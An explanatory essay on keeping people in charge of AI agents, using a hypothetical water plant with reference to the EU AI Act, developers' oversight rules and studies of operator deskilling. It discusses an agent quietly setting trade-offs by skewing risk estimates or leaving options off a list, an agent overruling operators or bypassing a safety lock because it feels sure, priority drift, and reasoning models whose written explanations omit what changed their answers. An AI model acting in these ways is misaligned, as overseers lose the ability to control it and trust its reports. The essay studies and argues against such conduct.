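The value of λ is a priority, so it belongs to the level of abstract function. If people set the functional purpose and leave the agent to choose λ, the agent decides how much danger users will bear for ten more units of water. People still set the purpose at the top level, but the agent has decided much of what that purpose means in practice. This is the main objection to the idea that authority over purposes is enough to keep people in charge.

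Despite the objection, the purpose still has content, because the instruction to produce safely rules out many plans. For example, a plan that yields 80 units with a risk of 5 is worse than both A and B on both counts, so no positive value of λ would favour it. The company can also set λ. If it writes λ = 4 into the agent's instructions, B scores 86 and A scores 84.

Even then, the agent can change the result in two ways. It may estimate the risk of plan A at 3 instead of 4, in which case A scores 88 and wins. Or it may leave a plan off the list. Suppose a plan C yields 97 units with a risk of 2. C is the best of the three for any λ between 1.5 and 7, but a manager who sees only A and B will never choose it. Estimating risks and finding options are matters of competence, so the company may have good reason to leave them to the agent. But unless the company has some way to check the estimates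 and look for missing options, setting λ will give it little control over the result.

An agent could also try to infer λ from the company's past decisions. Suppose the company once gave up 10 units of water to remove 2 units of risk, but another time refused to give up 12 units for the same reduction. This suggests that λ is between 5 and 6. Any value in that range favours plan B, so an agent that chose B would be interpreting a priority that people had already set. If the records showed only that λ was between 2 and 4, either plan would fit them, and an agent that picked one without asking would be setting the priority itself.

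Past decisions are not always a good guide to what people with authority wanted. In 1987 a British ferry capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and 193 people died. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions in several parts of the shipping company, where people each tried to cut costs in their own work and none could see the whole picture. He argued that pressure to save money and effort steadily moves organisations towards the limits of safe operation. This could have happened without anyone at the company choosing a low λ for the ferry as a whole. An agent that learned its priorities from such a company's records would treat years of small cost savings as company policy.

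A board of directors could prevent this by reviewing the trade-offs that the agent has inferred and confirming or changing them. The board wouldn't have to approve every plan, but it would have to look at actual choices between water and risk, because almost anyone will agree to a goal as general as "produce safely".

### Responding to human reasons

Campaigners and governments discussing autonomous weapons in the 2010s wanted them to remain under "meaningful human control", but had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed one with two conditions. They thought having a person somewhere in the process was not enough, because that person might only press a button whenever a light came on. Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The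 other, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it.

A system can produce the right results so far without meeting the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by checking for snow in the background, since most of the wolves in its examples stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an agent that always supplies the hospital first may be following the company's ranking, or it may have learned to favour the user with the largest pipe. A tester could find out by putting the care home first in the ranking and seeing whether the agent changes what it does.

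Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged reasons on a scale from proximal to distal, by how closely they influence what the system does. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, leave the motorway to get home, and get home to sleep well before work. Steering is the most proximal of these intentions. The laws and moral norms of the driver's society are more distal than any of them. The chain resembles Rasmussen's means-ends links, because each step outward explains why the previous one is taken. But the chain connects the reasons of different people, whereas his hierarchy describes a single plant.

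Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to a fatal accident in 2016, in which a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a lorry that was crossing the road. The car responded well to the driver's proximal intentions. For example, it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But it did not respond to his plan to arrive safely, because it failed to detect the lorry and didn't slow down and stop at the side of the road when he ignored its warnings to stay alert. They conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control, if the automation responds better to what people want.

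In principle, the water plant could meet the tracking condition with nobody supervising it. The reasons have to be human, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow them to come from designers, programmers or legislators instead of an operator. If the town council ranks the users, and the agent follows the ranking and changes its behaviour whenever the council changes its mind, the agent is tracking the council's reasons even if the control room is empty. A manager across town who knows the agent's limits and accepts responsibility for it could satisfy the tracing condition, so "human control" in this sense doesn't guarantee a job for a supervisor.

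It works less well in situations the council never considered. If a warehouse catches fire at night, the agent can fall back on a more distal reason, such as the council's wish to protect life, and send water to the fire brigade. But if that would leave the hospital short of water, both uses protect life, and the council may have no view on which should come first. In that case, the agent has no human reason to track until somebody forms one. The agent must be able to reach someone with authority in time, though that person doesn't have to be at the plant's console.

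Another risk is counting people as in control when they have very little control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio criticize an older model of driving for this. In that model, a vehicle is under a person's control if it follows the person's general plan. The person may hold only "very loose reins", because they don't understand the processes that carry out the plan. A council that sets a ranking but never checks how the agent applies it would be in much the same position.

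### When reasons conflict

People at different points on the scale may want different things. As an illustration, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest two rules for an automated car. It should act on a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and it should follow the most proximal reason that passes this test. In one of their stories, a tired driver passes an accident and tries to drive on. His car follows the law on assisting accident victims instead of his commands, so it disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest and help.

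John has lost control of his car, though by this standard the car is still under human control. An operator could lose control of the water plant in the same way. If the law protects the hospital's supply and the operator tries to cut it off, an agent with these rules will refuse, which may be exactly what the legislature wanted. So an argument for human control isn't necessarily an argument for control by whichever human is present.

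The two rules work badly when the distal reason is vague. Almost any order from an operator can seem to conflict with "produce safely" if the agent chooses a high enough λ. An agent that both interprets distal reasons and must give them priority could overrule everyone nearby on behalf of someone distant who has never considered the case. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rules as only one possible policy. They note that other policies could give more weight to individual freedom, and they leave open the moral question of which reasons to track. A water company might reasonably give distal reasons priority only where they are specific, such as a legal minimum for the hospital, and otherwise have the agent follow the operator and report the disagreement.

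Veluwenkamp (2022) found a further ambiguity in the tracking condition, which could refer to motivating reasons, the ones people act on, or normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, her belief is part of her motivating reason, but the weather gives her no normative reason to take one. Other researchers had mostly interpreted tracking in terms of people's intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons, because theories of moral responsibility depend on them. A person whose beliefs and desires result from manipulation still acts on them, but isn't in control in the way that responsibility requires.

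This reading seems to undermine people's authority. If the system should respond to the reasons people actually have, and a machine becomes better than people at identifying those reasons, then the machine seems to serve people best by ignoring what they decide. If the council puts the swimming pool ahead of the care home because it wrongly believes the care home has its own tank, an agent that knows better should tell the council. If there is no time, the council would probably want the agent to supply the care home. But if the council knows all the facts and still prefers the pool, an agent that overrides that decision is no longer interpreting the council's purpose, even if it has excellent arguments for doing so.

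The distinction between correcting facts and replacing priorities won't settle every case, because people often mix the two. But it allows the agent to use its competence to serve the council. The agent's right to correct a mistake depends on the council's own aims, and it can check its interpretation afterwards by asking.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives providers and deployers different kinds of authority. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system "under its authority".

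At the water plant, the provider would be a software company and the deployer would be the water company. The software company might specify that its agent is for controlling levels and temperatures in small water plants. The water company decides that the plant should supply a hospital at 40 °C. People set both purposes, but only the second is the plant's functional purpose. The Act defines an AI system's performance by the provider's purpose, so the agent could perform perfectly in the legal sense while the plant failed to supply the hospital at 40 °C.

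Lawmakers took the idea of an intended purpose from product safety law, where it suits products like lifts and toasters. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, says that it fits general-purpose AI less well. Some providers of these systems were already trying to reduce their regulatory exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies. A provider can therefore set the intended purpose partly to avoid responsibility for what its customers do.

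The Act's rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components in the water supply. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it in a safe state.

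These are mainly powers to refuse. An overseer at the water plant could stop the agent from cutting off the hospital, but the Act doesn't entitle the overseer to decide that the hospital should come first. The deployer decides that, within the law. Oversight under the Act aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so overseers use their veto largely on behalf of the people affected. When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This applies however accurate the system is, though the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

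The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. A skilled operator who has to phone a manager before stopping the agent wouldn't meet this requirement, nor would a director who may stop anything but can't read the displays. However, a legal requirement can't by itself ensure that overseers will be able to use their authority when it matters.

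An explanatory passage of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also refers to built-in limits that the system cannot override. The lock on the hospital's valve is such a limit. People exercise authority through it in advance, when they install it, and again when the operator decides whether to open it.

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems and to August 2028 for another. The European Commission considers AI agents to fall under the Act's existing definitions, although the law has no separate category for them. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that the authorities had published no guidance specific to agents by early 2026.

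Nannini and colleagues are especially concerned about agents whose behaviour changes during use. The Act treats a change as a substantial modification if it alters the intended purpose and nobody planned for it in the original assessment. But an agent that learns from its work may change gradually. Suppose the agent at the water plant starts with λ = 5 and, after many quiet months, comes to act as if λ were 3. It will switch from plan B to plan A, although nobody decided to accept more risk. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace their drift.

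### Developers' own rules

The companies that develop language models also write rules about whose instructions the models should follow. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current stage of AI development. Claude may disagree, and may decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but should not resist oversight by deception or sabotage. Anthropic justifies its own role in this oversight by pointing to existing laws and norms, which make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, rather than by claiming superior wisdom. This argument from accountability would still apply if Claude became the better judge.

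OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions from late 2025, sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developers who build products with the model, then those of users. The model should work out what people mean as well as what they literally say, but should not adopt further goals of its own. People therefore set the purposes, and the model has considerable freedom to interpret them. The λ example shows that this freedom can include choosing a trade-off that people left unstated. The Model Spec generally calls for the model to fill such a gap with its best guess, and nobody will mind that for a formatting question. When the choice is between water and risk, the model would do better to ask.

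A draft code of conduct that Microsoft published for its models in September 2026 ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Under such a code, an agent that could save the hospital's supply only by bypassing the lock would have to leave the lock alone and call the operator. If the operator is asleep and the agent is right, patients will suffer. But the company installed the lock for cases where the agent is sure and wrong, and an agent that bypasses locks whenever it is sure will bypass them in those cases too.

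Rasmussen's chain from government to plant did not include the developers of a general-purpose model. A water company that uses one of these models accepts priorities written by a firm that may be on another continent and know nothing about the plant. This should rarely cause conflict, since developers want their models to serve legitimate customers. But the plant's owner is no longer the only party between the law and the machine, and a change to the developer's rules could alter how the agent handles a shortage even if no one at the water company asked for it. The developers' documents also describe intended behavior, which training may not fully achieve.

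### Writing down the reasons

An agent or operator can interpret a purpose better with a record of why people wanted it, but supervisors seldom have one. According to Rasmussen and Goodstein, this may do no harm in a plant of moderate size, because staff learn the reasons for most rules through their daily work. But in a large and dangerous plant, some rules exist for events that nobody there has seen. The nuclear industry dealt with this partly by having technical advisers on call. Rasmussen and Goodstein suggested in 1987 that a computer could collect the reasons for design choices, along with the company's policies on production and safety, as rules in ordinary language. Language models are much better suited to using such a collection than the expert systems of the time were.

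*Rasmussen's legacy* (2017) explains that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson based her intent specifications on the abstraction hierarchy. These specifications record the reasons for a system along with its requirements. The top level contains the system's goals and the limits it must respect. Lower levels cover the principles of the design, the behaviour required of each part, and the physical equipment or program code. Links between the levels let a reader trace a detail back to the goal it serves.

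At the water plant, one requirement might be to keep at least 1,500 kilograms of water in the first reservoir. An agent given only this number can either obey it or break it. The intent specification would also include the reason, which is that the hospital needs 20 minutes to switch to its own emergency supply and uses 1.25 kilograms of hot water per second in the meantime (1.25 × 1,200 seconds = 1,500). If the hospital later installs equipment that switches in five minutes, anyone who reads the reason can work out that 375 kilograms would now be enough. During a shortage, the other 1,125 kilograms could go to the care home.

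But knowing the reason for a rule doesn't entitle the reader to change it. McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, distinguish three things that people in a chain of command need to pass on: what they intend, which rules apply, and who has the authority to act. They write that people almost always communicate these separately and that this is a common cause of control failures, but give no data on how common. In one of their examples, a chief executive asks the head of personnel to find a new executive within two months and bring back the three best candidates. The intention and the authority are clear, but the company's hiring rules are kept elsewhere.

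Authority can also move back and forth during a task. McDermott and Folds describe a driver who chooses a route in the navigation app Waze and presses "start", which hands management of the route to the app. If other drivers report an accident ahead, the app offers a new route and returns the decision to the driver, who can look at the details first or simply accept. The driver's intended destination stays the same throughout.

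The entry for the hospital's reserve could therefore include who set it, who may change it and how to reach them. The manager might let the agent adjust the reserve by up to 100 kilograms on its own and require a phone call for anything more. The agent that notices the hospital's new equipment could then propose 375 kilograms to the manager the same afternoon and keep at least 1,400 kilograms in the reservoir until she answers.

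## Whether people can do the work of the upper levels

The manager has the authority to let the agent cut the hospital's reserve from 1,500 kilograms to 375. To decide well, she needs to know how much water the plant has and how quickly it can make up a shortage. She also needs to know why the reserve exists and what would happen at the hospital or the care home if either went short. It would help if she had made such decisions before and seen the results. People who run a plant by hand learn much of this from the work, but when an agent runs it, somebody has to arrange for the manager to learn it.

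The state of the plant is the easiest part to supply. Around 1990, Vicente and Rasmussen developed ecological interface design, a way of designing displays that show the operator the constraints at every level of the hierarchy. The name comes from ecological psychology, which studies people together with their surroundings.

### Making a balance visible

In a conventional control room, each sensor has its own dial. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to tying a shoe by typing commands to two robotic arms while watching 15 meters, which show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. The meters show the necessary facts, but it would be very hard to tell from them that a lace had snapped.

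An ecological display shows how the readings relate to one another. A working plant obeys constraints, such as that water flowing into a reservoir and not flowing out must raise the level. A fault breaks at least one of these constraints, but Vicente and Rasmussen point out that the operator can notice this only if the display includes every quantity in the constraint. Nobody knows beforehand which constraint will break, so the display has to cover every constraint that matters to the plant's goals. A designer who works out what an operator needs for each fault on a list of known faults will miss the faults that aren't on the list.

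For the first reservoir, a designer could draw the inflow as a bar above a bar for the outflow and join their ends with a line. The line is vertical when the flows match and slopes when they don't. In the earlier leak, 9 kilograms per second entered and 8 reached the users, so the line would slope as if the level were rising, while the level shown beside it stayed constant. The operator could see the contradiction without arithmetic.

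Vicente and Rasmussen set out one principle for each kind of behaviour. The display should support skill by letting operators act on it directly, for instance by dragging a valve symbol with a mouse. It should support rules by making each cue correspond to one real constraint. It should support reasoning by laying out the abstraction hierarchy, so that operators don't have to keep a whole network of causes in their heads.

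They also listed the limits of the method. Designers can't display a constraint they don't know about. Sensors are noisy, so the readings never balance exactly, and some quantities are impossible to measure. Putting information on a screen also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at it or interpret it correctly.

A computer can check the same balances, and control engineers were already building automatic fault detectors that did. Vicente and Rasmussen chose to leave the diagnosis to the operator. When an agent is in charge, the operator can also compare the agent's account with the display, which the agent didn't produce. If the account and the display both depend on the same faulty thermometer, though, they will agree and both be wrong.

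### Experiments with the two reservoirs

In the first experiment with DURESS, the simulation behind the water plant, Vicente and Rasmussen compared two displays. The physical display showed the equipment settings and the plant's target values. The other display added the functional information from the levels in between. Novices and people with a theoretical grounding in such systems watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds at a time, then recalled the final readings and said what, if anything, was wrong. They had no training in diagnosis and never learned whether their answers were right.

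The functional information improved diagnosis, but mainly for people with theoretical knowledge. People who remembered the functional quantities well also tended to diagnose accurately, whereas memory for the equipment settings made no significant difference. People remembered runs less well when the simulated plant broke the laws of physics, even though the graphics were the same. The advantage therefore depended partly on what people already understood, not on the graphics alone, so a good display can't replace learning how the process works.

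In *Design of Information Content and Layout for Process Control*, Ham and Yoon summarise two later experiments with DURESS II, a version that people controlled themselves. Pawlak and Vicente found in 1996 that people detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately with the ecological display. In 1998, Janzen and Vicente studied how people divided their attention among the levels. Those who often used the higher-level functional information did better than those who relied mainly on the physical readings. Using this information may have made them better operators, but people who understood the plant well may also have been more inclined to use it.

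Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had students work with DURESS II for six months, comparing an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports that the students started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019) reports that students who used the ecological display organised their knowledge around functions and goals, but that some learned only superficially. They had received no initial training and used the display without thinking about what it showed.

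Borst and colleagues tested whether the benefits of an ecological display would last after it was removed. They taught 16 aerospace students five standard ways to keep two aircraft apart. Half the students also trained with the display, which marked every combination of speed and heading that would lead to a conflict for a chosen aircraft. On the second day, all the students used only an ordinary radar screen. Borst and colleagues excluded two students whose behaviour was unusual, leaving seven in each group.

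The two groups kept the aircraft apart about equally well. But the students who had trained with the ecological display sent aircraft on significantly shorter detours in four of the five types of conflict. These students thought aloud about alternative solutions and their effects on other goals in 11 of 35 test runs, compared with 4 of 35 in the other group. They also seemed slower to respond, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The display apparently encouraged them to consider goals that the standard solutions left out. The experiment took only two half-days, so it can't show how long the habit lasts.

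### Harder tasks and licensed operators

Ham and Yoon tested which levels of information help people, using a simulation of the part of a nuclear power station that turns steam into electricity. They kept the graphics plain. In an earlier experiment, they found that adding generalized functions to the physical readings helped people more than adding mass and energy balances. They suspected that people couldn't easily connect the balances to the equipment without the generalized functions in between.

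Ham and Yoon then compared three displays that all showed the purposes, the generalized functions and the equipment. The second added balances, and the third also grouped each balance with the flows that affected it. When 12 undergraduates used the displays to diagnose faults, the balances had little effect that they could distinguish from chance. In the next, harder experiment, 15 graduate students had to bring several readings into set ranges within eight minutes and hold them there, and a fault occurred partway through. The table gives averages per problem.

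| Measure | Without balances | With balances | Balances grouped with their flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from targets before the fault | 324 | 310 | 271 |
| Deviation from targets after the fault | 394 | 210 | 59 |
| Alarms for readings outside their limits | 89 | 44 | 25 |
| Automatic rescues from a very unsafe state | 1.23 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Before the fault, the differences were small enough to have been due to chance. After it, the students with the grouped display stayed far closer to their targets. The balances therefore helped most when the students had to diagnose a fault while keeping the plant running, and they helped more when the layout showed the means-ends links. A designer who adds a panel of energy figures in a corner of the screen may get much less benefit.

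These were students with no experience of process control, and most of the evidence comes from people like them. Nine of the 12 earlier studies that Ham and Yoon list used only students. Students have the advantage of coming to a new display without the habits that working operators have built up over years.

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested six crews of licensed professionals at the research centre in Halden, Norway. The crews ran a full simulator of a nuclear plant identical to their own, using three kinds of display: a computer version of their usual panels, an improved version of that and an ecological one. The written procedures covered the fault in only three of the six scenarios. An expert scored the turbine operators' actions against solutions that specialists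 had worked out in advance.

The ecological display gave a clear advantage only before the first alarm, in events the procedures didn't cover. After the alarm, and throughout the scenarios with procedures, the differences were negligible. Vicente and Rasmussen's theory had predicted that the display would also help operators deal with unforeseen events after the alarm. The sample was small, and Lau and colleagues had adjusted the scores for workload. Still, the result matters because noticing trouble before an alarm is a large part of a supervisor's job. Catherine Burns and others reported separately on how well the operators in the same experiment understood the situation.

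Lau and colleagues also describe a study by Greg Jamieson, one of the team, with licensed operators in a full petrochemical simulator. Its results supported many of the laboratory findings, so the benefits aren't confined to students or to DURESS. But people in a simulator know something will probably go wrong within the hour. An operator on a quiet night shift doesn't have that warning, and a display that works well for an alert person may do little for someone who has stopped looking at it.

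### Goals that came with the task

The experimenters set the goals in all this work on process control. Ham and Yoon displayed the safe ranges and the demand for electricity. Lau and colleagues asked the crews to keep the reactor at its original power and operate it safely. The participants had to work out whether the plant was meeting its purposes and how to correct it if it wasn't, but they didn't have to decide which users should get less than they needed. The experiments therefore show that people with good displays can do the part of upper-level work that involves balances, but give no comparable evidence about setting priorities.

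The wider literature has the same gap. Bennett and Flach (2019), in *Ecological Interface Design: Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential*, found that the method had been remarkably successful where natural laws constrain the work, as in process control, but that researchers had largely ignored work that depends on people's intentions. *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* comes closer to such work. It reports that experienced army officers got significantly better results with an ecological display on six of seven measures. But the measures, which included reports on friendly and enemy forces, workload and access to information, concern how well the officers knew the situation more than how well they chose what to do.

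A display can still help with priorities. Vicente and Rasmussen suggested adding the limits of safe operation and the regulator's rules to the physical constraints. The manager's screen could show the legal minimum for the hospital next to the water available, and how long each user could manage at each rate of supply. She would then know the consequences of each choice, but would still have to decide how much an hour without hot water matters to the care home.

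People can evidently do upper-level work without handling the equipment themselves. *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams* reports interviews with staff at two energy distribution companies. Managers worked mainly at the levels of functional purpose and abstract function, and operational staff worked mainly at the two physical levels.

But the managers in those companies had colleagues who did handle it. The researchers describe both groups and the technology as parts of one problem-solving system. If an agent replaces the operational staff, the managers keep their levels but lose the people who could tell them that a valve always sticks in cold weather or that a figure on the screen looks wrong. A company that promotes its managers from the control room would also lose the place where they learned how the plant works. The interviews can't show how much either loss would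 matter, since they recorded what people did while both groups were still there.

### Losing practice

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need to step in. Operators who no longer control a process by hand become clumsy at it. They also lose knowledge of the process, because people build up such knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and recall it more easily if they use it often. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge also observed that the first generation of supervisors relied on skills learned under manual control, which later generations would never have had.

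Operators can lose this practice quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the water plant has a shortage about once a month and five operators share the shifts. Each operator then ranks the users two or three times a year. If an agent settles 11 of the 12 shortages, the operators together decide one a year, and each gets a turn about once every five years. The case left to them is likely to be the hardest of the 12, since the agent couldn't settle it.

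Bainbridge's remedies included having operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift and practise on simulators, though she noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need help, may therefore require the largest investment in training. Few owners will welcome this, because they bought the system partly to save on staff.

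Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended the argument in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). As AI becomes more capable and adaptive, people find it harder to understand and have less chance to learn how to compensate for its weaknesses. AI's fluent language makes it even harder for them to judge how far to trust the system. Endsley also argued that AI wasn't yet intelligent enough for many of its intended uses. That claim has weakened since 2023, but the other problems get worse as AI improves.

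Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths in the bowel. They compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

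A drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but this was not a controlled experiment. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those done with the software, and tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for the software to mark the spot. Patients would be no better off either way, though a habit of waiting might be easier to correct than a lost skill.

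An older experiment with pilots suggests that different skills fade at different rates. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots still handled the controls mostly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising a failed instrument. This is evidence against the hope that supervisors will keep their judgement and lose only their manual skills.

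New staff may never acquire a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. A single session is weak evidence about a whole career, but the result fits Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of supervisors.

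### Whether judgement about goals fades

These studies measured whether people could find a growth, fly an aircraft or understand a program. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who supervise AI get worse at weighing one goal against another, so any answer is an inference.

Such judgement might decline less than skill at diagnosis. A manager compares the needs of different people at home, at work and when she votes, and an agent in the control room doesn't take away that practice. Operators may also have little of this skill to lose. The trained operators Rasmussen studied mostly recognised a situation and acted without weighing goals, so automation can't have deprived them of much practice.

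But there are reasons to expect it to fade. To decide whether the hospital or the care home should have the water, the manager needs general decency, but she also has to know that the care home's boiler takes an hour to restart, or that the hospital asks for more than it needs. She learns such things by dealing with shortages and hearing the complaints afterwards. If the agent deals with the shortages, she may keep her values but no longer know how they apply to this plant.

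Feedback is also poorer than for manual skills. An operator who turns a valve too far sees the level change within minutes. A manager who gives the water to the hospital may never find out what would have happened if she had sent it to the care home. People could therefore have decided such cases for years without getting much better at them. If so, researchers would have to compare the performance of supervisors of AI with the actual past performance of managers, which may not have been very good.

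Researchers could measure a decline by checking whether a person's choices are consistent, which doesn't require agreement on the right priorities. In the earlier example, an operator who prefers plan A to the safer plan B values a unit of risk at less than about 3.3 units of water. If the same operator then gives up 8 units of water to remove one unit of risk, the choices conflict, unless the plans differ in some way not included in the numbers. A tester could count such conflicts before and after a year of work with the agent, and compare the counts with those for operators who worked without it.

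An operator could consistently apply the wrong priorities, so consistency isn't enough. The tester could also change one fact, such as the hospital's new equipment, and see whether the operator notices that the change affects the ranking. Someone who has been approving an agent's rankings for a year may well keep approving the old ranking.

### The designer's reasons and the machine's

The manager also needs to know the designer's reasons, which the people who run a plant are seldom told. In terms of the hierarchy, Rasmussen and Goodstein found that manuals explain how to work up from equipment to functions, but not how to work down from a purpose to the pump or limit that serves it.

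An AI's explanation of why it recommends an action, however long, is not a substitute for the designer's explanation of what a limit is for. The AI can explain its recommendation clearly and still be mistaken about the limit.

Suppose the manager asks why the first reservoir must hold at least 1,500 kilograms. If someone recorded the reason, the agent can show her the document. Otherwise, it may offer a plausible guess, such as that the water keeps the heater covered. She checks with a technician, who correctly tells her that the heater needs only 300 kilograms. This makes the guess more convincing, and she lowers the limit to 300. But the reserve was there to cover the hospital's 20-minute switch to its own supply, and 300 kilograms will last only four minutes.

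Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, seeing the model's answers with explanations likewise improved people's accuracy mainly on the questions the model had got right.

An AI's explanation also does not always match how it reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. Newer models may explain their answers more accurately, but a supervisor who reads only the explanation cannot tell whether they do.

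Rasmussen and Goodstein thought it critical that a computer be able to explain and justify its conclusions. They also wanted it to display neutral facts that operators could check against their own observations, and they warned that credibility could suffer if a system mixed facts with rules of thumb and other people's advice. Their approach suggests judging an explanation by whether it leads the supervisor to something she can check without the agent. "The hospital can now switch over in five minutes" is useful because she can phone the hospital to confirm it. Even a well-argued claim that "this plan best balances the interests of all users" gives her nothing to check.

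### Finding a role that people can fill

AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic, considers three ways for people and AI to share control. In the first, the AI assists a person who remains in full control. In the second, the person and the AI learn from each other as they work. In the third, the AI runs the network by itself under human supervision. The choice affects who makes the decisions and how much practice people get.

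Zinsli and colleagues advise settling the human role first. For the water plant, that would mean checking what each role requires. A manager who only approves the agent's rankings needs enough practice to recognise a bad one, but approving gives her very little. If she ranked the users herself, she would get that practice, but she would take longer and might rank them less well than the agent.

The company could combine the two when there is time. In each shortage that develops slowly, the manager would rank the users before seeing the agent's ranking, then compare her reasons with the agent's. At 15 minutes each, 12 shortages a year would take three hours. She would keep some practice at ranking, and the agent might learn that the care home's boiler takes an hour to restart. The company would also see from their disagreements whether she was catching the agent's mistakes or adding her own.

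If a pump fails at night and a reservoir will run dry in ten minutes, there is no time for this. The agent would have to follow priorities that the manager had set beforehand, and the operator would need a narrower task, such as checking that the hospital's supply valve is open.
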